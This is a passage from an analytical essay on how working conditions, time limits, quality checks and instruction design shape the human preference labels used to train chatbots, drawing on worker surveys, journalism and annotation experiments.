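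The Spinoff's annotator, who worked for a large data company until September 2025, went through most of these steps, but mainly wrote prompts and model answers rather than comparing answers. The company recruited people with postgraduate degrees. New recruits read long documents on how to rate answers for accuracy, instruction following, style and safety, then took an online assessment. The company paid $350 for this work, which took seven or eight hours, but later training was increasingly unpaid. Such a test suits a developer who wants annotators to extend its designers' judgement, but anyone who consistently interprets "helpful" differently may fail.

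Guidelines determine how thoroughly an annotator checks an answer, as well as what she checks for. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that in 2023 Google told some raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, to grade answers from their "current knowledge or quick web search" and that they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check". One training example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug. A rater could presumably still look up the dose properly, but only if her deadline allowed it.

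Companies also differ on whether annotators may use an AI model. The vendors for HelpSteer3-Preference took measures to prevent it. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, so that they could finish in five minutes instead of researching for an hour. If raters rely on Gemini to judge Gemini's answers, their ratings are not independent evidence that the answers are right.

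No set of guidelines covers every case. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to be 97% accurate while working from documents that did not cover the range of answers they saw. Such a rater still has to use her judgement, as Manwaring and Wood would have predicted. But she loses the authority to say that her judgement was reasonable, because a checker can later mark it wrong against a standard she has never seen.

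The answer options restrict annotators' judgement further. HelpSteer3-Preference's scale has no zero, so an annotator who thought two answers were equally good could not say so. Several workers in the US study were frustrated that they couldn't give nuanced feedback that might have improved the model. A former Outlier worker said that the projects were subjective but that the company liked to call them objective.

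### The Gemini rule on skipping

An annotator who can't tell which answer is right may do best to leave the pair to somebody else. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's guidelines for Gemini instructed raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", as quoted in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). GlobalLogic then passed on a new rule from Google that raters should "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" but should rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge.

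According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, raters could still skip a task only if it was missing essential information, such as the whole prompt or answer, or if it contained harmful content that they needed to sign a special consent form to see. One contractor objected in an internal message that "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy" by passing the task to someone with more expertise.

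Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters not only check content but also give useful feedback on style and format. She said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help Google measure how well its systems work.

The first part of this reply is reasonable, since someone who knows nothing about cardiology can still see that an answer is badly organised or ignores half the question. But the same contractors also rated truthfulness, and a lay rater comparing two answers on a rare heart condition may well prefer the more fluent one even if it is wrong. Other lay raters would probably prefer it too, so adding more of them wouldn't cancel the error. The harm therefore depends largely on how Google used the notes in which raters said they lacked the knowledge, and Google hasn't said. If it ignored those raters' accuracy ratings, the new rule did little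 harm and gave it extra information about style. If it averaged them in with the rest, it was partly measuring how convincing Gemini sounded.

If the second part of the reply is correct and the ratings served only to measure Gemini's performance, the rule did not directly distort the labels that trained it. However, outsiders cannot always distinguish evaluation work from training work. Fraizer describes one GlobalLogic rater, Ricardo Levario, as grading and rewriting AI answers and drafting detailed instructions for training Google's products.

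Companies also have a reason to restrict skips. Annotators skip for reasons other than ignorance, and more than 60% of the workers in the US study said they sometimes skipped or passed on tasks because the time allowed was too short. If a company let everyone skip freely, it might get many labels for short, easy pairs and few for long, difficult ones. It could avoid that by sending skipped tasks to specialists, but specialists cost more.

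Projects differ in whether workers can decline a task. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers rated AI answers to tasks from the labour market, participants first said whether they understood a task and whether it was realistic and representative. If not, they got another one. Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics and that they can stop a task at any time. Workers who stop may still lose pay or future work. By contrast, an expert interviewed by GIZ's researchers described content moderators who could not skip anything in their queue.

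### Three ways to limit time

In 2023, some Bard raters had only three minutes to audit an answer, according to Bloomberg documents described in OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*. Short limits were still in use at GlobalLogic two years later. A contractor there told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task, and felt like "a factory worker for knowledge".

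The effect of a time limit depends on what happens when it runs out. On some Outlier projects, the task expired. A former worker there described losing an hour's work and the pay for it after going over a one-hour limit. This gives an annotator who is nearly out of time a strong reason to submit whatever she has, even if she has just noticed a problem with the answer she was going to choose.

Elsewhere the annotator can continue, but without pay. A rater at Telus, another vendor, believed that the company paid only for a task's estimated time. Telus paid some of its raters $14 an hour. If that is correct, a rater on that rate who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task would earn $1.17, or $7 an hour. Raters could still choose to take more time and care, but doing so would lower their hourly pay.

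A company can also set an average time per task, which gives raters more discretion than a fixed cut-off. Under "average estimated times", a rater could spend twelve minutes on a hard pair and make up for it on easy ones. But she may not know how far behind she can safely fall. One GlobalLogic contractor said raters worried about where they stood in "the pack", because everyone was under the same pressure. The Spinoff's annotator learned that high-quality work submitted within the limit had still been too slow, and never found out what speed the company wanted.

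All three systems direct the work by setting its pace. They also discipline annotators when they lose money or their place on a project for missing the limit, so Edwards's categories don't divide the steps perfectly. Two vendors with the same five-minute timer could therefore impose very different limits on judgement if their penalties differ.

### Checks, scores and penalties

One Telus rater says the company scores its raters every week on quality-control tasks. Fraizer reports a 97% accuracy target for content moderators at GlobalLogic, the same figure the rater in Texas gave for AI answers. How much disagreement this allows depends on the number of checks. A rater could depart from the fixed answer three times in 100 checked items and still meet the target, but a single departure in 20 would leave her below it, at 95%. GlobalLogic has not published how it calculates accuracy, or whether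 it counts a defensible disagreement the same as a careless mistake.

A human reviewer can make allowances that aren't possible when work is checked against a fixed answer. But reviewers don't always know more than the people they review. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a non-expert had marked down their work. Appeals took time, and managers advised producing more good work to raise the average instead. For someone in that position, a correct answer may not improve the score, because the reviewer has to accept it first.

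Companies do need some form of checking. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* excluded and recollected about 43% of its initial data. It removed participants who gave nearly the same rating to everything, spent very little time on the pages, contradicted themselves or gave implausible estimates of how long tasks would take. This is one of the few published rejection rates for people rating AI answers, and it suggests that a buyer who accepted everything would get a lot of worthless data. The rate can't be treated as typical for vendors, whose annotators have passed tests and may depend on the work. Some filters could also exclude honest participants, such as someone who gave five answers the same rating because they thought them equally good.

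Annotators often don't know what they have to do to stay in good standing. In the US study, only 14% called the standards completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Colleagues can sometimes help, but Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators aren't allowed to ask one another too many questions.

These scores matter to annotators because of how they are paid. The Spinoff's annotator started at $40 an hour. The rate then fell in steps, to $25 for a set number of minutes and then to about $14 until the task timed out. On many projects the only options were to continue at the lower rate, prepare in unpaid time or hand in poor work. People could also lose their place on a project if they scored low for quality or speed.

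In the US study, 31% of workers had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One Outlier worker was locked out for three months for breaking "community guidelines", with only a template email as explanation, until a friendly manager stepped in. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that the platform withholds its reasons to avoid helping scammers. Scammers are a real problem for any platform that pays strangers by the task, but withholding reasons leaves honest workers to guess what they did wrong.

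Companies can also discipline raters for reasons unrelated to the labels. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reported that the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint in February 2025 accusing GlobalLogic of banning talk about pay on its internal forums and firing Levario for raising the subject. If these allegations are true, raters may also have become more reluctant to complain about timers or guidelines.

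### How far to trust the US survey

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's study is the broadest source on these practices in the United States. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers at 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. More than half of the workers given average estimated times for tasks felt that these were often too short to complete a task accurately. According to the summary, 87% of all respondents were "regularly" assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

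The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) had a stake in the results. It was trying to organise workers at GlobalLogic, one of the vendors with the most respondents, and it published the results with a list of demands. That doesn't make the answers false, but the percentages are hard to generalise because of how the partners found respondents. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. People with a grievance are more likely to see such a survey and spend time on it. Fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement could also have kept other unhappy workers away, so the bias may run in both directions. Nobody has a list of US data workers from which to draw a random sample.

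The numbers are also smaller or weaker than they first appear. Only 69% of respondents, about 110 people, had time estimates, so "more than half" could mean fewer than 60. The 87% seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's breakdown, 20% said it happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. Most people would call the first two groups regular, which gives 46%, still a lot of people judging things they don't feel prepared to judge.

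Respondents' jobs included rating chatbot answers, ranking search results, moderating content and writing text. AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't report responses about time and training separately for workers who compared AI answers. They asked workers whether they had enough time, but did not measure whether the work was accurate. The study is good evidence that short timers, unclear standards and unpaid suspensions exist at several vendors, but we can't tell from it what share of preference labels come from people working under these conditions.

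### Kenya and Brazil

Evidence from poorer countries describes closer supervision, but hardly any of it concerns preference labels. Arends interviewed a Kenyan worker under the name Grace, who earned about $230 a month at the outsourcing firm Sama. She worked nights in Sama's Nairobi office on Meta's AI systems, including those for its smart glasses. She checked in with a biometric scan and turned on Sama's attendance software. Meta's own system also tracked her activity, including her productivity and bathroom breaks. In April 2026, Sama made her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant after Meta ended the contract. Neither company replied to Arends.

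Grace's account shows how closely a client can monitor people it doesn't employ. Google's raters at GlobalLogic work remotely and for a different employer, but in both cases a technology company sets terms for the work while another firm deals with the workers.

Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, traced 17 data-work firms across 43 African countries and surveyed 81 workers. Nearly all of those who gave a location were in Kenya. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 83% reported fear of reprisal for speaking up and 63% reported unclear expectations or guidelines. A manager described enforcing a quota of 50 tasks a day. But 78 of the 81 workers were content moderators, 18 of whom also labelled data, and only three did labelling alone. A union distributed the questionnaire, and 83% of respondents were out of work when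 they filled it in. Pidoux and colleagues call the study exploratory and don't claim it is representative.

Many workers across Africa and South and Southeast Asia have short contracts or no written terms, according to GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026). They would have little to cite if they wanted to challenge a rejected task. One expert interviewed for *Engineered precarities* mentioned a limit of 50 seconds a task, but the paper doesn't specify what the task was.

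Dias found people in Brazil working for Meta, through the vendor Appen, to check facts in posts and advertisements. They had to classify 40 posts an hour, for about $0.10 per post. Some of the posts dealt with politics or the country's devastating floods. Under this pressure and without adequate guidelines, workers often turned to ChatGPT instead of using their own judgement.

These time limits shouldn't be applied to preference labelling, because reading two long answers takes more time than reading a post. The Brazilian case is still relevant because it shows that annotators may respond to tight control by letting a machine decide, and a client who looks only at the finished labels may not notice.

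### What the companies have not published

Vendors often require workers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Bhattacharjee, in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, argues that technology companies use these agreements to silence workers through fear. Dias found that training materials were also confidential, and that Appen's terms forbade workers from discussing confidential information in outside groups. When she asked Appen and Meta how they trained content moderators in Brazil and calculated their pay, both declined to answer. Developers usually don't disclose which vendors they use.

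Some secrecy is justified, because guidelines can reveal a company's plans to competitors and reference items are useless once annotators know the answers. But neither reason justifies withholding summary figures such as the median time allowed for a comparison, the share of annotators who fail the test or the share of labels that reviewers reject.

Outsiders can't estimate how many preference labels come from annotators on short timers, or how often a company forbids them to skip. NVIDIA's datasets are the best-documented commercial examples. Wang and colleagues describe their scales, filters and vendors in some detail, but not how long annotators had or how much work the vendors rejected. The accounts from GlobalLogic, Telus and Outlier contain more about timers and penalties, but they mix comparisons with other tasks and come mostly from people who were unhappy with the work. Outsiders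 also don't know whom the checks remove. A 97% target could remove people who click at random, or careful annotators who disagree with the answer key.

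## Do annotators report their own judgement or the answer they expect to be accepted?

An annotator who keeps losing pay for unusual answers may stop giving them, even when she thinks they are right. This effect is hard to test because a label looks the same whether the annotator believed it or only expected a checker to accept it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who watched annotators work and asked them how they decided.

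### Guessing what the client wants

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They observed projects and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at other labelling firms and with engineers who use the labelled data. Clients normally supplied the categories. One client asked the Sofia company to label each face in a set of photographs by sex, age and ethnicity, with seven ethnicities to choose from.

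A potential client let annotators in Buenos Aires invent their own categories for vehicles filmed at a petrol station. They could have decided for themselves whether an SUV was a car, but they worried about what the client would think. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the company's quality analyst said. The company was competing with others for a contract, so it had a commercial reason to guess. A reviewer on the team remembered being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, when she concluded that she "had been wrong all along".

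Most annotators at the two companies did not feel that anyone was imposing the labels on them. When the researchers asked how one could tell that a woman in a photograph was over 65, an annotator zoomed in on the skin around the woman's eyes and insisted that everything was clear. Annotators also assumed that clients knew best, because only the clients knew what the product was for. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang see this as a form of power that works because people take it for granted. But some of the labels may have been obvious, and Coyne's category of extension covers annotators who are supposed to ask what the client wants. Evidence for the claim about penalties would have to come from cases in which an annotator holds one view and reports another.

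Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, found that some annotators knew their own judgement differed from the answer the client would accept. They analysed 210 sets of instructions and conducted 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at a Buenos Aires company. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan who labelled hateful posts, said the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. He added that "if they don't consider something hateful, they will mark your work as wrong".

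Some instructions contained open threats. One set included the statement "We value your individual opinion and review each result", followed by "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". A worker can't tell from this whether an honest minority opinion counts as low quality. The platforms also held back earnings until a worker had accumulated between $5 and $12, and anyone banned before then lost the balance. Workers averaged about $20 a week, and one used her earnings to pay for insulin. A ban could take more than half a week's income.

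These two studies share the Buenos Aires company and some interviews, so they are not fully independent. Miceli and Posada found the Venezuelan workers through Facebook and Discord groups and then through other workers. Hardly any of the tasks involved choosing the better of two answers. Neither study compared the labels of people who faced penalties with those of people who didn't, so the interviews show that some annotators knowingly defer, but not how often.

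### The interviews behind a large claim

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from seven leading conferences. In *The Consensus Trap*, they argue that consensus among annotators is "manufactured through the refusal to pay for dissent". If they are right, high agreement arises partly because annotators can lose pay for disagreeing.

The number of papers adds little support to this particular claim. Munir and colleagues make it in the introduction, citing a 2015 article by Lilly Irani on the culture of microwork and an interview study of nine people. They return to it later in the review, citing Miceli and Posada along with two other studies of data workers.

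In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked nine Mechanical Turk workers to talk through their decisions as they labelled tweets for hate speech against women. One called being subjective "a big no-no for me on MTurk", because many clients refuse to pay over subjective criteria. Another followed clients' rules even when she disagreed with them, but said she sometimes stood by her own values and got into trouble for it. A man with more than four years on the platform thought his standing gave him some power to take his own view. A fourth said he would use the client's definition of hate speech if the instructions gave one, and his own if they didn't.

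Hettiachchi and colleagues concluded that money outweighed personal values for most of the annotators. That is a reasonable conclusion from nine interviews, but Munir and colleagues go further, writing that annotators "frequently report" that subjectivity is frowned upon.

The same study also contains evidence against the idea that fear of rejection is enough to produce consensus. A separate group of 109 workers labelled tweets on the same platform, where clients can reject work without paying. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was only about 0.15 on whether a tweet was hate speech and 0.09 on which kind it was. The workers probably could not tell which answer the client expected, so the threat of rejection could not make them conform to it.

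Hettiachchi and colleagues also found that workers who scored higher for moral integrity, meaning that they try to act on their principles in private as well as in public, matched the experts' labels less often (correlation −0.61). They take this as a sign that workers had to suppress their values to match the experts. The correlation could also arise because workers with high scores flagged more tweets as hateful. The experts had judged 90 of the 140 tweets harmless, so anyone who flagged a lot would have disagreed with the experts more often.

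### What happens when a company pays for agreement

An annotator might hide her view if she is paid for agreeing with others. Suppose the company pays her $1 if her choice matches that of another annotator picked at random, and nothing if it doesn't. She prefers answer B, the short, correct account of why bread goes stale, but expects 70% of other annotators to choose answer A, the full page with headings. On pairs like this one, she can expect to earn an average of 30 cents for reporting B, which is 40 cents less than for reporting A.

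If 70% of annotators prefer A and everyone reports their own preference, two annotators agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If everyone instead reports the answer they expect others to choose, and they all expect A, agreement rises to 100%. Most of them do prefer A, but they would have reported it whatever they thought, so the label records what annotators expected one another to choose rather than their own views.

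Those expectations can also be wrong. People sometimes hide an opinion because they mistakenly believe that few others share it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The Noisy Channel's *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010) describes how this could spoil a market in which people bet on a group's opinion. It could spoil labels in the same way. If 60% of annotators preferred B, but all the annotators expected most others to choose A and answered accordingly, every label would be A.

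People seem able to switch from reporting their own judgement to giving the answer they expect to be accepted when asked. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in which workers gave more consistent labels when they answered as they thought the majority would.

No vendor is known to pay for preference labels in exactly this way, but some practices create a similar incentive. For HelpSteer2, the data company removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Where a reviewer decides whether a label is acceptable, the annotator can make the same calculation by predicting the reviewer's opinion instead of her colleagues'. An annotator who must meet a 97% accuracy target has even less freedom to disagree honestly.

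Companies can reply that unchecked work would be worse. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) predicts, without assuming bad intent, that unmonitored annotators will answer at random to save effort. Checks also catch fraud. A label from someone who never read the answers doesn't reflect anyone's own judgement either.

A company can reduce the conflict by choosing its reference items carefully. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), researchers recruited 90 annotators through Prolific to compare answers. They hid two reference items among seven ordinary pairs and paid a bonus, worth half the basic fee, to anyone who got both right. Half of the annotators got obvious attention checks as reference items, and the rest got realistic pairs for which a reward model was more than 99.99% sure which answer was better. The realistic pairs were better at separating good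 annotators from poor ones.

Reference items like these should catch inattention without punishing much honest disagreement, because few careful readers would dispute the answers. With only two items, though, someone clicking at random would earn the bonus a quarter of the time. The reward model was trained on earlier labels, so the pairs that were easy for it may include some on which earlier annotators shared a bias. And because the checks look like ordinary pairs, a nervous annotator may still choose the expected answer on every pair.

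### Payment rules that reward honesty

Economists have designed rules, known as peer prediction, for paying people to answer truthfully when questions have no answer key. These rules still compare annotators with one another, but they adjust the payment so that annotators can expect to earn more by answering honestly.

One version pays more for a match on an answer that people expect to be rare. Suppose people generally expect 80% of annotators to choose A and 20% to choose B. Because B is expected to be four times rarer, a match on A pays $1 and a match on B pays $4. An annotator who prefers B expects 30% of others to agree with her, partly because her own reaction is some evidence of how people react. An annotator who prefers A might expect only 15% to choose B.

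| | Reporting A earns, on average | Reporting B earns, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator who prefers B | $0.70 | $1.20 |
| Annotator who prefers A | $0.85 | $0.60 |

The peer truth serum is a bonus scheme under which annotators earn more by answering truthfully. In the experiments reported in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, it corrected biases that workers shared, which hiring more workers could not have done, and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

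The company has to know the general expectation before it can set those prices. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoided this requirement by asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of what share of others would give each answer. His method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% choose B when the average prediction was 20%, B scores the logarithm of 30/20, or about +0.41, and A scores the logarithm of 70/80, or about −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Prelec proved that people maximise their expected score by answering truthfully, even if they believe they are in the minority.

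The proof relies on conditions that annotation rarely meets. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, note that the mathematics requires large samples, although earlier tests had used small ones. HelpSteer2-Preference had three to five annotators per pair, so one person's choice would change the share of annotators choosing each response by at least 20 percentage points.

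Peer prediction also usually assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common each answer is. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this unrealistic assumption the biggest barrier to using the method. The paper proves that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can make up for differing beliefs, but it scores language models rather than paid annotators.

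A quality threshold can undo the incentive too. In the example above, B pays more on average because of an occasional $4, but an annotator who will lose her place unless she matches her colleagues on most pairs should still choose A, which has a 70% chance of a match. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing rule naturally protected honesty under such payment schemes without strong assumptions. They designed one that does, but their guarantee covers only questions with two possible answers, and many preference labels use longer scales.

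These rules make honesty the best choice when other annotators are honest. If annotators agreed in a chat group to report B every time, each would earn $4 a pair.

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 incentive schemes for online workers hired to analyse the content of a website. It tested the Bayesian truth serum against simpler incentives, including appeals to do the right thing, bonuses for accuracy or agreement, and fines for inaccuracy or disagreement. Social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect. The Bayesian truth serum and the fine for disagreement clearly performed best, according to a summary by the researchers reproduced in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011).

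This result counts against the view that punishing dissent must damage labels. Both schemes gave workers a reason to think about how other people would answer, which may have prompted them to look again at the website they were describing. Those were questions of fact, so researchers could check the answers. When the question is which answer people prefer, annotators who think about other people's answers can end up reporting those instead of their own preferences, which are what the developer wants to measure. The comparison also had fairly little data for deciding which schemes worked best. The slides for *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* report a regression on 1,233 observations, or about 88 per scheme if they were evenly spread.

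Research on RLHF has only recently begun to examine whether annotators answer truthfully. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most earlier work assumed they do. It studies people who misreport to steer the model, such as someone who exaggerates a mild political preference so that it counts for more. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), removing the incentive to misreport can make the final model worse. For most paid annotators, money is probably a stronger motive than influence over the model. An annotator could easily lose a day's pay, but could hardly hope to change the model as one of the 6,400 people who labelled HelpSteer3-Preference.

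### Shared guides and chatbots

Annotators also help one another work out what clients will accept. Miceli and Posada found that Venezuelan workers wrote guides in Spanish for tasks whose instructions were in English or badly translated. The guides explained the categories, gave examples and offered tips on keeping accuracy scores high and avoiding bans. Workers also used Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn each other about faulty tasks that marked correct answers as mistakes.

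A guide can improve labels, because annotators who misunderstand the English instructions aren't judging what they were asked to judge. But it can also make the labels less independent. If a hundred annotators follow one experienced worker's advice that the client never counts a certain phrase as hateful, their agreement on that phrase mostly reflects that worker's guess about the client.

Chatbots make it easier to find the expected answer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked a few dozen Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. Later that year, Veselovsky and a larger group estimated that around 30% did so on a summarising task on Prolific. Asking workers not to use a model and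 making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved this share. The summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another.

Those estimates can't be applied directly to preference labels. Writing a summary takes more effort than clicking on an answer, so workers have more to gain by delegating it to a chatbot. But a click leaves no text for a detector to examine, and chatbots have become much more capable since 2023. A company that requires a written justification, as NVIDIA did, has text to check, although annotators can have a chatbot write that too.

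Paying annotators for agreement would make the problem worse. AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more often than humans did. Annotators who paste in a chatbot's judgement therefore have a good chance of matching each other without communicating, and the company would see them as its most reliable workers.

### Objecting, and playing along

Annotators can object openly instead, though this is easier in an office than on a platform. Workers at the Buenos Aires company organised and won fixed salaries and benefits, then negotiated over healthcare and working from home. They made these demands about their working conditions rather than the clients' categories. Managers filtered workers' concerns about tasks, which rarely reached the client, and the Venezuelan platforms gave workers no way to send clients feedback. Better conditions could still affect the labels indirectly, because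 someone with a secure salary risks less by disagreeing.

Annotators can instead leave a task. The experienced man whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed signed out of tasks that conflicted with his values. This keeps his labels honest, but it also removes his view from the dataset, so the remaining annotators may agree with each other more.

Some of this resembles the game of "making out" that Burawoy described among machine operators. Like the operators, annotators who study a client's taste and trade tips on keeping their scores high are using skill to succeed under rules someone else made. Many of them accept those rules as fair. One of the Mechanical Turk workers said of clients, "you're paying for it, so you should get what you're paying for". Heron's objection is stronger here, since a woman who depends on a platform for her insulin has little choice about whether to play.

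The operators also knew their quota, whereas annotators often have to guess what will count as a good label. An inspector could still measure the operators' parts, but when an annotator reports the answer she expects a checker to accept, the checker can only compare it with the expectation she was trying to meet.

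## Do detailed instructions and divided tasks improve labels or distort them?

Clear instructions might make an annotator's labels more honest, because she has less need to guess what the client will accept. They might also replace her judgement with the client's, and dividing the task might hide context she needs. Researchers can measure these effects by giving different groups the same items and changing only the task design. Most of these experiments concern hate speech or simple office work, and only one of those described below used pairs of chatbot answers.

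### Giving an opinion or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive guidelines, which ask annotators for their own view, from prescriptive guidelines, which give them a view to apply whether or not they share it. They argue that dataset creators should choose one or the other. When a dataset mixes the two, its labels reflect neither people's opinions nor a consistently applied policy.

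To show the difference, they recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, split them at random into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They asked the first group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, told them to disregard their own feelings and linked to detailed guidelines. The third group got the question about criteria with only a one-sentence definition, which required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

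| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines cut disagreement between annotators from about 26% to 6%. Annotators who were asked about "criteria" but given only a short definition disagreed about as often as those giving their own opinion, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided the two groups. Annotators with a vague rule seem to fall back on their own views. If so, a developer who asks for the more "helpful" answer with little further instruction is probably collecting opinions, even if they think they are applying a policy.

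The gap would be smaller on ordinary material, because Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and they put equal numbers of men and women in each group to encourage disagreement. They didn't report whether the labels made under the detailed guidelines were correct, for instance by comparing them with the labels the guidelines' writers would have given. Their result therefore supports the claim that scripting annotators with detailed guidelines makes them agree more, but not the claim that it also makes them share the designer's mistakes.

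### Copying the designer's examples

Guidelines usually contain worked examples, and annotators may pick up patterns from them that the designer didn't intend to teach. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers wrote questions to test language models. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples, such as "What is the name", and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the workers' questions. In one set of questions about how long events last, all three examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

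To check whether people would use "how long" to ask about duration without prompting, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students in the field write questions with and without examples. The phrase appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. In another task, where the examples favoured "What is the name", that phrase appeared in 32% and 8% respectively. So "how long" is partly the natural phrase, but the examples made people use it more. The sample was small, although the effect appeared in both tasks.

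Adding more examples did not reliably solve the problem. In five of the datasets, the pattern appeared even more often in workers' responses than in the instructions, which contained relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a large, varied pool of examples and showing each annotator a different random selection. Annotators might still copy the examples they saw, but they would copy different ones, so their errors would partly average out instead of being shared.

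Someone writing a question has more opportunity to copy than someone choosing between two answers. Worked comparisons could still have a similar effect on preference labels, though Parmar and colleagues did not test this. If the longer answer is better in most of a guideline's examples, annotators may conclude that length counts in an answer's favour and apply this to the page about stale bread.

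### Teaching people to choose as the algorithm expects

Some designers want to influence annotators' choices. Any RLHF algorithm relies on an assumption about how people's preferences follow from what they value, and it will learn the wrong values if that assumption is false. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose as the algorithm assumes they do, rather than change the assumption.

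The participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move cost a point, each coin earned a point, and reaching the goal earned 50. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. On the first path, the vehicle spends three moves driving away from the goal and collects two coins, for a score of −1. On the second, it spends three moves driving towards the goal, for −3. Someone who judges a path by the sum of its points, called its partial return, will choose the first. But that path leaves the vehicle thirteen moves from the goal, so it can finish with at most 36 points, compared with 40 on the second path. Someone who judges a path by how far it falls short of the best possible play, called its regret, will choose the second.

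Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one of these methods. The simplest was to display each path's partial return or regret. In groups of about 40, this clearly moved choices towards the displayed figure, although nobody had told participants to use it. Training people to calculate one of the figures also worked, in groups of ten. But when the trained participants moved on to a different game, only those who had learned partial return still chose differently from an untrained group. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired those trained on it.

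Changing only the question had smaller effects. The researchers asked nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another nine "Which path do you prefer?" The first group relied somewhat more on partial return. Asking about "better decision-making" made no statistically significant difference. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question intended to promote one way of choosing significantly promoted another. Designers therefore can't assume that rewording a question will have the effect they want.

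Everyone had learned the game's scoring, so the researchers could check whether an algorithm trained on people's choices recovered that scoring well enough to play almost perfectly. In most of the experiments, steering people helped the algorithm do this. But it learned comparatively poorly from the group that was taught to use partial return and then judged the same game, even though their choices fitted the algorithm's assumption much better than untrained people's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial-return assumption, under which different scoring systems can be hard to tell apart.

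A developer collecting labels for a chatbot can't run this check, because it doesn't know how annotators privately score answers. If new wording changes the labels, the developer can't easily tell whether people are expressing the same preference more clearly or have adopted a different one. The experiment's particular methods also matter less for chatbots, since most language model training uses judgements of single answers, for which partial return and regret are largely the same.

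### The same questions on different screens

Labels can change even when the instructions don't. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 Americans through Prolific to judge whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and three annotators in each layout labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

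| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
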